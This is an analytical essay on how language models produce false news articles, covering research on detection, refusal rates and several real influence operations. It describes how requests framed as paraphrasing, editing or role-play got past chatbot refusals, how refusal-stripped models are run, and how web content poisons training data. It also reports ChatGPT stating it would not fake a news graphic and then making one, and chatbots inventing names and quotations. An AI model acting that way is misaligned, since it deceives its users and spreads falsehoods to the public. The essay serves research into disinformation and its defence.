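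RoBERTa was better at detecting human-written false news after training on PropaNews than after training on Grover's articles, but its scores were still low. Huang and McKeown report these scores as AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. On articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, RoBERTa scored 65.3 with PropaNews training and 57.7 with Grover training. On articles from Snopes, another fact-checking site, it scored 53.0 and 48.4.

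### Were the older articles deceptive?

Pan and colleagues are right that the older articles contained mistakes. For example, Huang and McKeown reproduce a Grover article whose headline says Libya will restart three oilfields on September 1, but whose first sentence says it will restart two in mid-September.

The articles may still have deceived readers. Raters found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people, and they leaned slightly towards believing both Grover's articles and those of Huang and McKeown. Huang and McKeown write that earlier generators, including InfoSurgeon, produced fake news that people find hard to tell from real news. Nakov co-wrote both papers, which gave nearly opposite assessments within about a year.

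The best evidence for Pan and colleagues' view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked crowd workers a different question, whether a person or a machine had written an article. The workers were right 72.8 percent of the time with articles from Grover's largest version, well above chance. However, they could also see the original story's picture and caption, which Grover had no field for. In one case, the real article was about the French designer Jean Louis Iratzoki, and the caption named him. Grover, given the headline about a designer and the Basque Country, wrote about a "Ms. Madrid" who had been on hunger strike in jail. Without the caption, a reader would have had less reason to doubt Grover's article.

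A reader may suspect that a program wrote an article about fluoride and still come away worried about fluoride, and the experimenters did not measure beliefs before and after reading. Paid raters who know that some articles may be fake are also likely to be more alert than people scrolling through a news feed. The ratings support a weaker claim than the one Pan and colleagues make: the older articles were easier to recognise as machine-written, but many readers already found them credible.

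### Errors of grammar and common sense

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made machine-written text harder to tell from human writing. *Real or Fake Text?* reviews earlier studies and reports that trained evaluators reached at most 71.4 percent accuracy on text from a mid-sized GPT-2. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found that untrained readers did no better than chance with GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes, and that brief training raised their accuracy only to 55 percent.

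In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) looked at which errors had gone away. They took the first sentences of real English news articles and collected the journalists' own continuations, along with continuations generated by two sizes of GPT-2, Grover and GPT-3. Ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph and marked every problem they noticed, because each worker caught only some. The larger GPT-2 and Grover have the same size and design, so any difference between them comes from Grover's training on news.

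Errors of common sense and general knowledge became rarer with that training, as did passages that made no sense, and all three became rarer again with GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than Grover. Grammar errors fell up to Grover but no further with GPT-3, although human journalists still made fewer. Pan and colleagues mention grammar and common sense together, but of the two, only common-sense errors became rarer from Grover to GPT-3 in this comparison.

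GPT-3 still made odd mistakes. When asked to continue a story about Apple's rumoured car, it had Apple developing a Lincoln Navigator, which is another company's existing model. The number of errors also depended heavily on the settings for picking tokens. GPT-3 made more errors than the larger version of GPT-2 with the worst settings, and about as few as the journalists with the best. Some of the progress credited to newer models may therefore come from better settings.

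### Length and coherence

Comparing the 72.8 percent for Grover with the equivalent figure for GPT-3 almost certainly exaggerates how much the generators improved. In OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), people were right 52 percent of the time about news articles from the largest GPT-3, and 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model. These articles were only about 200 words long, while Grover could write up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that people identify machine text more easily in longer passages.

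Long text is difficult for any model that writes from left to right. The model is trained only on text by people but has to continue its own text when generating, so small oddities can build up. Zellers and colleagues measured this effect in Grover. Huang and McKeown's generator largely avoids it because it supplies only a sentence or two of an article otherwise written by a human journalist.

An instruction-following LLM can take the same shortcut, as the REVISE case shows. The user puts the complete real article into the prompt, so the model has already read what comes after the sentence it will change. This removes Grover's disadvantage against BART, even though the LLM still generates text from left to right.

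### From training a generator to asking for an article

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues collected a news corpus and trained a model on it to generate false articles. Huang and McKeown needed a summarisation program, two trained versions of BART, a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a program to find people's names. Pan and colleagues wrote one sentence of instructions for an LLM to create REVISE, which does much the same job.

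GPT-3 falls between the earlier fake-news generators and GPT-3.5. The OpenAI researchers didn't train it to write news, but they put three real news articles in its prompt as examples, which GPT-3.5 didn't need. Given only an opening sentence, such models could produce the wrong kind of text. Zhang and colleagues mention that GPT-3 might continue the start of an article as if it were a tweet and generate replies to it.

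LLMs also gave users a different kind of control. Grover's user fills in fields, but the article may not follow them closely. Raters gave its propaganda 2.64 out of 3 for how well it matched the headline, compared with 2.85 for human-written propaganda. InfoSurgeon's user can edit facts but has to express them as entities, relations and events. Huang and McKeown's program picks the sentence to replace and BART generates the new falsehood, so a user could not have told it to change Anthony Fauci's figure from 70 percent to 50 percent. With an LLM, a user can specify the false claim, length, style and source material in one request, in ordinary language.

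This flexibility extends to languages. Huang and McKeown's method works only in English and would need new training data for each additional language. Macko prompted general-purpose models to write disinformation texts in ten languages.

The savings in money are harder to estimate than the savings in skill. Zellers and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting data and $25,000 training the largest Grover model. Pan and colleagues paid between 1 and 4 cents for a 200-word article from GPT-3.5, so at 2023 prices that $35,000 would have bought roughly 900,000 to 3.5 million short articles. But Grover's creators released it to other researchers, and an attacker who obtained a copy would not have had to pay for the training. Huang and McKeown kept their generator private and published only the detectors and the data, so an attacker would have had to rebuild the generator.

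### Differences of degree and of kind

Most of the improvement in the articles is a matter of degree. Grover and GPT-3 are the same sort of model at very different sizes, and the errors that separate them gradually became rarer. Raters were already giving Grover's propaganda good marks for credibility in 2019. The drop in price and the increase in available languages were also changes of degree, but they were large enough that people who could never have trained a model can now produce false articles.

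Models that follow instructions differ in kind from the earlier special-purpose generators, as the four cases in Pan and colleagues' taxonomy show. Grover could do roughly what CTRLGEN does, and Huang and McKeown's program resembles REVISE. None of the older generators could produce the REIT list, because they wrote news articles and could not be asked for anything else. GENREAD has no older equivalent, because people didn't ask Grover everyday questions and so could not publish its mistakes in good faith.

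## How an LLM produces a false news article, by accident or on request

An LLM can produce a false news article by accident, and a person who wants one seldom has to say so. In both cases, the model adds one probable token after another. Malice, the first property in Pan and colleagues' taxonomy, belongs to whoever requests or publishes the article, and the wording of the request often doesn't reveal it. In 2023, Chen and Shu gave ChatGPT seven kinds of request, 100 times each. It refused most of the requests that simply asked for misinformation, but few or none of the others.

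### Hallucinated news

A news report of a council meeting has a date, a vote count, a councillor's name and usually a quotation, and an LLM fills in these details whether or not it has the facts. If someone asks for a report on last night's meeting in Port Ellery and supplies no notes, the model may invent a Councillor Harris and a quotation in which she regrets the decision.

Chen and Shu use the term "hallucinated news" for false news that an LLM writes in response to a harmless request. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, produced it every time they made such a request. The invented details tend to be dates, names, addresses, numbers and quotations, and readers in their study seldom recognised them as false.

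Chen and Shu count an attempt as successful if ChatGPT does not refuse, so the 100 percent rate means that it always wrote something. The rate does not measure how much of the text was false. Their request also did not name an event. A model without access to current reports can only answer such a request with old news or fiction, and the fiction misleads people only if someone publishes it as news.

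In a more ordinary accident, an LLM answers a question about a real event and gets part of it wrong. A journalist who copied that answer into an article would publish misinformation in good faith. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that the assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time, a figure that covers poor sourcing and missing context as well as factual errors. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, 20 percent of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. In May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini repeatedly named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April.

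A chatbot could avoid some of these errors by declining to answer, but chatbots did this less often as they gained web search. The Decoder reports that in audits by NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, chatbots declined 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. A chatbot that can search can produce an answer about almost any story, even when the only pages it finds are wrong.

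### Arbitrary and controllable generation

Chen and Shu tested two methods of arbitrary generation, in which the model chooses the falsehood. One method lets the model choose freely, and the other gives it a subject and type, such as a rumour about politics. They also tested four methods of controllable generation, in which the user supplies a text. The table gives the share of the 100 attempts that ChatGPT did not refuse.

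| Method | What the user supplies and wants | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated news | No text; a news item | 100% |
| Totally arbitrary | No text; misinformation of any kind | 5% |
| Partially arbitrary | A subject and a type; misinformation that fits them | 9% |
| Paraphrasing | A false text; the same content in other words | 100% |
| Rewriting | A false text; the same content in a more convincing style | 100% |
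| Open-ended generation | A false sentence; a full article | 100% |
| Information manipulation | A true text; a version with a chosen kind of error | 87% |

The gap between 5 and 9 percent is small enough to be chance. Nor does a perfect score mean that ChatGPT would never have refused. If its true refusal rate for a method was r, the chance of seeing no refusal in 100 independent attempts was

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰

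If a method's true refusal rate were above about 3 percent, its chance of a perfect score would be below 5 percent, so the true rate for each of the four methods with a perfect score was probably no higher than about 3 percent. The difference between these methods and the arbitrary ones is far too large to be due to chance.

The four controllable methods serve different purposes. Paraphrasing can hide a text's source, because a search for the original wording no longer finds it. Rewriting gives a crude text the calm, informative tone of a news report. Open-ended generation, which is close to CTRLGEN in Pan and colleagues' taxonomy, saves the work of writing. Information manipulation, which is close to REVISE, is the only method that starts from true information. The user chooses a kind of error from Chen and Shu's list, such as outdated information or an incomplete fact, and the model generates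 the specific error.

When an LLM paraphrases, rewrites or expands a false text, the user supplies the falsehood. Chen and Shu took their false texts from existing collections, including 270 false articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. For expansion, they used only the opening sentences. When they plotted embeddings of the originals and of ChatGPT's versions in two dimensions, the two groups largely overlapped. This suggests that ChatGPT's versions kept the meaning of the originals, although such a plot is a rough test and could miss a changed number or name.

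Chen and Shu class all the controllable methods as intentional. This is reasonable for information manipulation, where the user has to ask for an error, but the other three methods work just as well for a user who believes the text. A Port Ellery resident who has heard that the library is closing, and wants a clear article to warn the neighbours, would send the chatbot the same sentence as the property developer who is lying about it, and would get much the same article.

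### What ChatGPT refused

ChatGPT usually answered the arbitrary requests by saying that it could not provide misinformation. Chen and Shu suggest that it complied with the harmless request for news and most of the controllable requests because they contained no term that marked them as unsafe. For example, a request to paraphrase a false text doesn't need to mention that the text is false.

Information manipulation does not fit this explanation. Its requests used the word "misinformation", as the arbitrary ones did, and ChatGPT still carried out 87 percent of them, so the refusals depended on more than that word. Chen and Shu call this surprising and leave it to later research. The obvious difference is that the user supplied an article. ChatGPT may have treated the task as editing, a very common request, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

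In tests from the same year, NewsGuard's analysts took 100 false narratives from their own database and told ChatGPT to reproduce them, as NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI* reports. The version based on GPT-3.5 reproduced 80. Two months later, its successor GPT-4 reproduced all 100, which shows that greater capability did not automatically make a model more likely to refuse. Because the analysts chose the falsehoods themselves, their test resembles the controllable methods more than the arbitrary ones, and the high rates are consistent with Chen and Shu's.

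Some of this pattern has lasted, since the newer models in *VEX-Bench* also often refused an explicit request for a misleading article.

### Changing the theme of a real article

Information manipulation does not show how well a model can falsify a whole article while keeping it coherent. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) studied this with health news in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*. They objected that Pan and colleagues' method changes only the part of an article that answers one question, so the rest may contradict the new claim. Other methods start from a short summary of a false event and produce articles with little supporting detail.

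Their own method, VLPrompt, has the model identify the main elements of a real article, such as its events and opinions, change some of them so that the article's theme changes too, and write a new version in the original's style and at its length. The name refers to variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it. Sun and colleagues write the analogy as

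P(X′) = Σ P(X′ | Z, Cₜ, Cₛ) P(Z, Cₜ, Cₛ)

X′ is the false article, Z the list of main elements, Cₜ the false theme and Cₛ the writing style. The formula describes choosing a combination of elements, theme and style, and then choosing an article that fits them. It is only an analogy, because Sun and colleagues don't train such a network or estimate any of these probabilities. In practice, this means the LLM alters the evidence and the conclusion together.

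One version of VLPrompt adds role-play. The model receives a list of malicious aims, such as causing social panic, and chooses one to guide its changes. This version was not the most productive, even though role-play is a well-known way of getting models to ignore their restrictions.

Sun and colleagues drew on 1,360 real articles from the US National Institutes of Health and the health site WebMD. They tried to produce 180 false articles with each method and had an LLM discard any that differed from the original only in wording. Plain VLPrompt gave a usable article in 64.7 percent of attempts, and the version with role-play in 47.2 percent. With role-play, switching to GPT-4 raised the yield to 52.7 percent, while the smaller open model Vicuna managed only 11.8. Since every attempt takes one request to write the article and another to check it, the average number of requests for a usable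 article is

2 / yield

This comes to about 3 for plain VLPrompt and about 16 for an adapted version of Pan and colleagues' method, which has a yield of 12.6 percent.

Sun and colleagues attribute the adapted method's low yield to the model's tendency to undo a small change when it tried to make the article consistent. If nine facts in an article imply 70 percent and one sentence gives 50, the easiest way to make the article consistent is to restore the 70. The model can therefore maintain a lie more easily if it runs through the whole article than if it appears in only one place.

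However, the comparison is biased towards VLPrompt. When two people reviewed 80 of the rejected articles, they agreed with the LLM on 57 and found the other 23 confusing, because the changes were real but too small to alter the theme. A small change is enough for an attacker who wants a QA system to give one wrong figure. The adapted method also had to generate its own question and false answer, which Pan and colleagues supply in advance. The yields measure how often each method changes an article substantially, so they are not comparable with Chen and Shu's percentages, which measure refusals.

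The same two people also judged whether articles looked real or fake, with ten false articles from each method. They were least likely to recognise the plain VLPrompt articles as fake, and role-play again made the results worse for the attacker. With so few articles and only two judges, the ranking could easily change in a larger test. The yields come from hundreds of attempts, so they are better evidence that the model did not need role-play to follow a plain editing task.

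When the reviewers compared the original articles with the false versions, they noticed that the models often reversed a claim and left the details unchanged. One original article reported that drinking more water can reduce the risk of heart failure. The false version reported that it increases the risk, but kept the same style and much of the unrelated material.

### Tests of chatbots in 2026

Chatbots can now imitate the look of a news report as well as write its text. In August 2026 CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, the four AI tools that Germans use most. Its reporters asked for posts that looked like they came from real news organisations and that each made one of eight false claims. According to Schäfer's *Fake News*, the claims included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Russian declaration of war, election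 fraud, and falsehoods about vaccines and climate change. Most of the posts imitated *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme. The reporters also tried a few other outlets and asked for screenshots of articles on news sites.

ChatGPT produced most of the fakes immediately, and simple workarounds were usually enough for the rest. Its results were the most realistic. While making a false screenshot of a *Tagesschau* article, it added a desktop and a browser window and wrote that these made the image look more real. In another run, it wrote that it could not make a graphic that presented an unsupported claim under a real news brand, and then made it anyway.

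Gemini complied even more directly, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* describes its fakes as visibly worse, with typical errors in the lettering. Copilot also imitated *Tagesschau*, and always added a small label marking the image as AI-generated. Meta AI produced something in only one case and left out the false claim.

Whether a chatbot imitated a news outlet also depended on the outlet. ChatGPT imitated *Tagesschau*, the tabloid *Bild* and CORRECTIV itself, but not the *New York Times* or the BBC, while Gemini imitated both of those. OpenAI did not explain the difference. A spokesperson told CORRECTIV that the company keeps improving its safeguards and that using ChatGPT to deceive others violates its policies. Later that month, Sommerhalder (2026) reported in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* that chatbots could also fake posts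 by Swiss media, and that ChatGPT's safeguards again had the largest gaps.

CORRECTIV warns that its test is not an overall verdict on the models, since other requests or outlets could give different results. The test covered graphics and screenshots, which contain much less text than a full article, and a model's safeguards for images may be weaker or stronger than those for text. The results therefore do not update Chen and Shu's percentages. The test does show that a chatbot's behaviour can differ widely from its company's rule against deception, even within one reply.

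A chatbot may also reject a falsehood when asked about it but still help a user present it as true. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports on a study by the Brennan Center, a US institute for law and policy. Text chatbots rejected well-known election myths, although they often got details wrong, while image generators still made convincing election fakes. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), chatbots mostly debunked recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia when NPR and NewsGuard asked about them. Good answers to such questions are therefore weak evidence of how the same products will respond to a user who wants a fake.

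### Why refusal is a weak barrier

A chatbot has to use the request and whatever else it knows to decide whether to refuse. For most news, this information is not enough. For example, "The council has voted to close the library" is true of some towns and false of others, and the wording doesn't show which.

Suppose that 1,000 people, each in a different town, ask a chatbot to expand that sentence into a short report, and that it is false in ten of the towns. A rule that considers only the wording must refuse the true and the false requests at the same rate:

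P(refuse | request, claim false) = P(refuse | request, claim true)

To stop nine of the ten false reports, the chatbot would have to turn away 891 of the 990 people whose towns really are losing a library. A company that wants people to use its chatbot for writing will not accept this. If the company sets the refusal rate low enough to keep honest users, nearly all the false reports get through.

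The chatbot could break the tie by checking the claim. This works best for old falsehoods, which is presumably why the chatbots in the Brennan Center study recognised election myths. A model could also use its medical knowledge to question the article about water and heart failure. News is harder to check because the evidence may not exist yet. Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been putting claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing its own checks, so the models have to answer without them. It has found multiple errors, including mistakes about where war footage came from. Fact-checkers may never look into a vote in Port Ellery.

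Even if a chatbot could detect that a text was false, it could not determine what the user meant to do with it. Novelists, satirists and researchers also ask for false news. For example, *MIRAGE* used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt real passages to test a defence. Refusing to write any false statement would block this work, and attackers could still use true statements selected to mislead.

Chen and Shu expect that filtering requests and trying to infer the user's intent will help against arbitrary generation. Estimating the model's uncertainty or retrieving reliable documents can reduce hallucinated news. They doubt that any of these measures will stop most controllable generation, and call for ways of checking facts while the model writes. A user who runs an open model on their own computer can also avoid any checks a chatbot company adds.

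A chatbot is more likely to refuse successfully when the deception is visible in the request. A fake *Tagesschau* post is deceptive even if the chancellor really has resigned, because *Tagesschau* did not publish it. A chatbot can recognise the brand without checking any news, and ChatGPT did refuse to imitate the *New York Times* and the BBC. It did not protect German outlets in the same way, but this seems to be a gap that safeguards could close.

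An attacker can, however, keep the deceptive part out of the conversation with the model. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes an Iranian influence operation, disclosed by OpenAI, that used ChatGPT and placed nearly 100 pieces in real media under the names of seven invented journalists. Even if every sentence in such a piece were accurate, its named author would not exist, and someone asking for help with an opinion article need not say whose name will appear on it.

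## What resources add: source material, money, knowledge and reach

The Iranian operators who placed their pieces in real media needed both text and editors who would accept it. Such resources can be ranked roughly by how hard they are to get. The easiest is a real article to alter, followed by money to produce articles in volume, knowledge of the target system, and finally the websites, accounts and contacts that put a text in front of readers and search engines. LLMs have made it very cheap to turn source material into large numbers of articles, but researchers disagree about how much this helps someone who lacks reach.

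### Source material

Real articles supply the checkable details in a REVISE article, and they also help a fake newspaper look legitimate. A site that carries a single sensational story looks suspicious, so the operator needs a steady stream of ordinary news around it, which is easiest to take from other outlets.

*Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, by the security company Recorded Future (2024), describes a network of fake news sites active in 2024. Its operators took articles from mainstream and conservative US media and from Russian state outlets, used an LLM to modify them, and published the results under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. According to the company, they did this less than 24 hours after the originals appeared.

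### Money and volume

Pan and colleagues paid 1 to 4 cents for 200 words. If the cost rises in proportion to length, an 800-word article costs 4 to 16 cents, and 10,000 of them cost $400 to $1,600. They also note that their model was about ten times as expensive as the one then behind ChatGPT, so 10,000 articles from the cheaper model would have cost about $40 to $160.

LLM companies usually charge by the token, so for any later model the sum is

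cost = articles × tokens per article × price per token

Ten thousand articles of 800 words come to about 10.7 million tokens, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. At $1 per million output tokens, generating them would cost about $11, and the cost rises in proportion to the price. The instructions and any source article cost extra because the model has to process them too.

| Writer | Price | 10,000 articles of 800 words |
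|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (2023) | 1 to 4 cents per 200 words | $400 to $1,600 |
| ChatGPT's model (2023) | about a tenth of that | $40 to $160 |
| Any model at $1 per million output tokens | 0.1 cents per article | about $11 |
| Any model at $10 per million output tokens | 1.1 cents per article | about $107 |
| A journalist in the Central African Republic | $50 per article | $500,000 |

The last row comes from *Propaganda machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026), which reports that a Russian operation paid the journalist Ephrem Yalike more for three articles than his usual monthly salary. At that rate, human writing costs at least 300 times as much as text-davinci-003 did, although Yalike could also report on local protests, which a model can't attend.

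However, writing is only part of the cost of a campaign. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three pieces per person a week, many of them memes or comments. Much of the work presumably went into running the fake personas and the 470 pages, accounts and groups that carried the content.

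The low cost of generated text may help newcomers most. C. Shawn Eib of the disinformation detection firm Alethea argues in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns.

### Knowledge of the target

An attacker who wants to influence machines benefits from knowing how they collect and select text. Some of this knowledge is about particular retrievers, and some is ordinary web design. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gives an example in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train LLMs, for pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names. Many Glassbridge pages load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's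 software doesn't run such scripts, so it had saved empty pages.

The same firms also publish press releases as plain web pages, and these did end up in training data. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a release about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The firms probably weren't thinking about crawlers in either case. DFRLab concludes that whether this kind of poisoning succeeds often depends on chance.

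### Reach

A new website starts with no readers, and publishing more articles won't necessarily attract any. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an AI-written site that got almost no traffic or social media engagement despite backing from large companies, political fundraising groups and PR firms. It had many competitors, since NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites rose from 277 in June 2023 to more than 3,700.

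One way around this is to borrow the name of an outlet that people already trust. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850 percent in a year. Between March 2023 and September 2026, Russian operations published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). They used Euronews's name 82 times. The operators add the broadcaster's logo and graphics to a clip, and sometimes a clone of a reporter's voice, to make it look worth forwarding.

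Links from trusted sites also extend a page's reach and help search engines find it. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* counted more than 1,900 links to one pro-Kremlin network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia.

### DC Weekly before and after it adopted an LLM

The best evidence on what an LLM adds to a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's site that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had posted before the operation became public. They compared its output before and after 20 September 2023, using 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

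Until that date the site copied articles word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan US site The Gateway Pundit. From then on the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched an article another outlet had published the same day. The operators carelessly left evidence of the method in some posts. One included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others ended with the model's notes on the slant the operators had asked for, such as cynicism about NATO. Some posts also contained scores for the source article's importance, so the operators probably used a model to choose articles as well as to rewrite them.

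After the switch to an LLM, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new output with the site's busier months. They left out the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down sharply, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. The operators chose when to adopt the LLM, so a larger budget, for example, could explain both the new tool and the extra articles.

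Wack and colleagues also argue that the site covered a wider range of subjects. They had a statistical model divide each article among 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how much each article mixes topics, not the range of topics across the whole site. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero.

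The change in sources is better evidence. After the switch, DC Weekly drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media. The LLM could translate the Russian articles and give the Fox News ones the slant the site's operators wanted, so they no longer had to find English articles that already had that slant. The subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both scores still rose after Wack and colleagues accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October doesn't fully explain the change.

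To test whether quality had suffered, they showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, choosing ten articles at random from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers rated the site's credibility almost the same in both periods. An LLM could therefore rewrite partisan news at scale without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, at least on this subject.

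However, Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people visited the site before and after the switch. The site succeeded with more than a dozen carefully invented stories, such as one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The thousands of rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look real.

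### John Mark Dougan's network

John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia, managed DC Weekly. The BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and similar ones soon appeared. By September 2025, Recorded Future had counted more than 300 new sites that year in the network it calls CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). At least 141 of them posed as French media, and others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages new to the network.

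Dougan publicly complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. Recorded Future believes that he now runs modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on his own servers, with the model's refusals removed, and that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, helped to pay for the servers. No AI company can suspend such a model. But the versions Recorded Future considers most likely have only 8 billion parameters, and removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. One article included a statement generated by the model that it couldn't visit external websites and would rewrite the text from its existing knowledge.

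In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed his work. A man who, according to earlier press reports, belongs to a GRU unit regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. According to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), the data also include a simulation of the program Dougan developed to distribute disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. CORRECTIV checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the leak.

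Most of the network's AI-written text seems to be filler. Of 35 US-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in 2025, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. A year earlier, the network's new AI-generated articles had received almost no amplification on social media, while its targeted, human-produced content was gaining an audience. The network gets much of its reach from influencers who share its fabricated stories.

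People sometimes use a model on the fabricated stories as well as the filler. A false "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, published in June 2025, ended with a model's comments on its own rewrite. Graphika, a social media analytics company, examined nine influence operations and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI and were often bad at using it, as NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

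### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, the largest documented operation of this kind, mostly republishes articles. It put out 3.6 million in 2024 on 150 domains, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). ISD's *Link by link* reports that they come mainly from pro-Russian Telegram channels, with some from state media and other sources. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) says the network does not generate original content, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) notes that it relies heavily on machine translation. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, has suggested that some of the content may be AI-generated, but the falsehoods generally come from elsewhere.

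The American Sunlight Project also believes the network's main audience is machines, and argues in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network appears designed to flood LLMs with pro-Kremlin content. DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 articles are still a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, which adds roughly 2 billion items a month.

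DFRLab's evidence about Pravda is weaker than its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data. The model it tested was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. The same test failed for another Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a model does not necessarily learn text that has been archived.

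Leaked plans suggest that other operators have similar ambitions. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that Project 2026, a plan by Russia's Social Design Agency, called for fabricated stories and an alternative information ecosystem. The agency proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). It built at least three sites that imitated Wikipedia, but the hosting company blocked them.

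### Was text ever scarce?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. More supply increases consumption only if people want misinformation they can't find, or if there was too little of it before. They see no sign of either. False stories were already free and plentiful, and most went unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumes most of them, and these users stand out for their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access. Human attention is also limited, so reaching people remains the bottleneck, however easy writing becomes.

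They apply the same reasoning to quality. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, and AI can improve both, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

The record of real operations largely supports them in the case of human readers. Before DC Weekly had an LLM, it could get text for free by copying it. If a site's total audience stays at 50,000 views while its output grows from 1,000 articles to 2,400, the average views per article fall from 50 to 21. Dougan's network depends on influencers, and the well-funded AI news site failed without an audience. Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur.

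But their argument concerns misinformation in general, and articles making a particular false claim can still be scarce. Before LLMs, few propagandists would have paid someone to write fifty articles about the library in Port Ellery. False articles in small languages can also be scarce, because a human translator may be expensive or hard to find. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects elsewhere could be larger.

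Their claim about attention also applies less well to machines. A retriever can score every page in its index, including pages that no person has visited. If a chatbot then uses a false page in an answer, the falsehood reaches a reader without any influencer or following. This matters most for data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. It is uncertain how often this happens. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two LLMs often repeated Kremlin-aligned claims on such topics, whereas ISD found that popular models rarely cite Pravda links.

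Pravda shows that an operator can flood the web by copying existing articles. An LLM adds new wording, translation and a chosen slant, which let the operator cover topics for which no suitable article exists and make an article harder to trace to its source.

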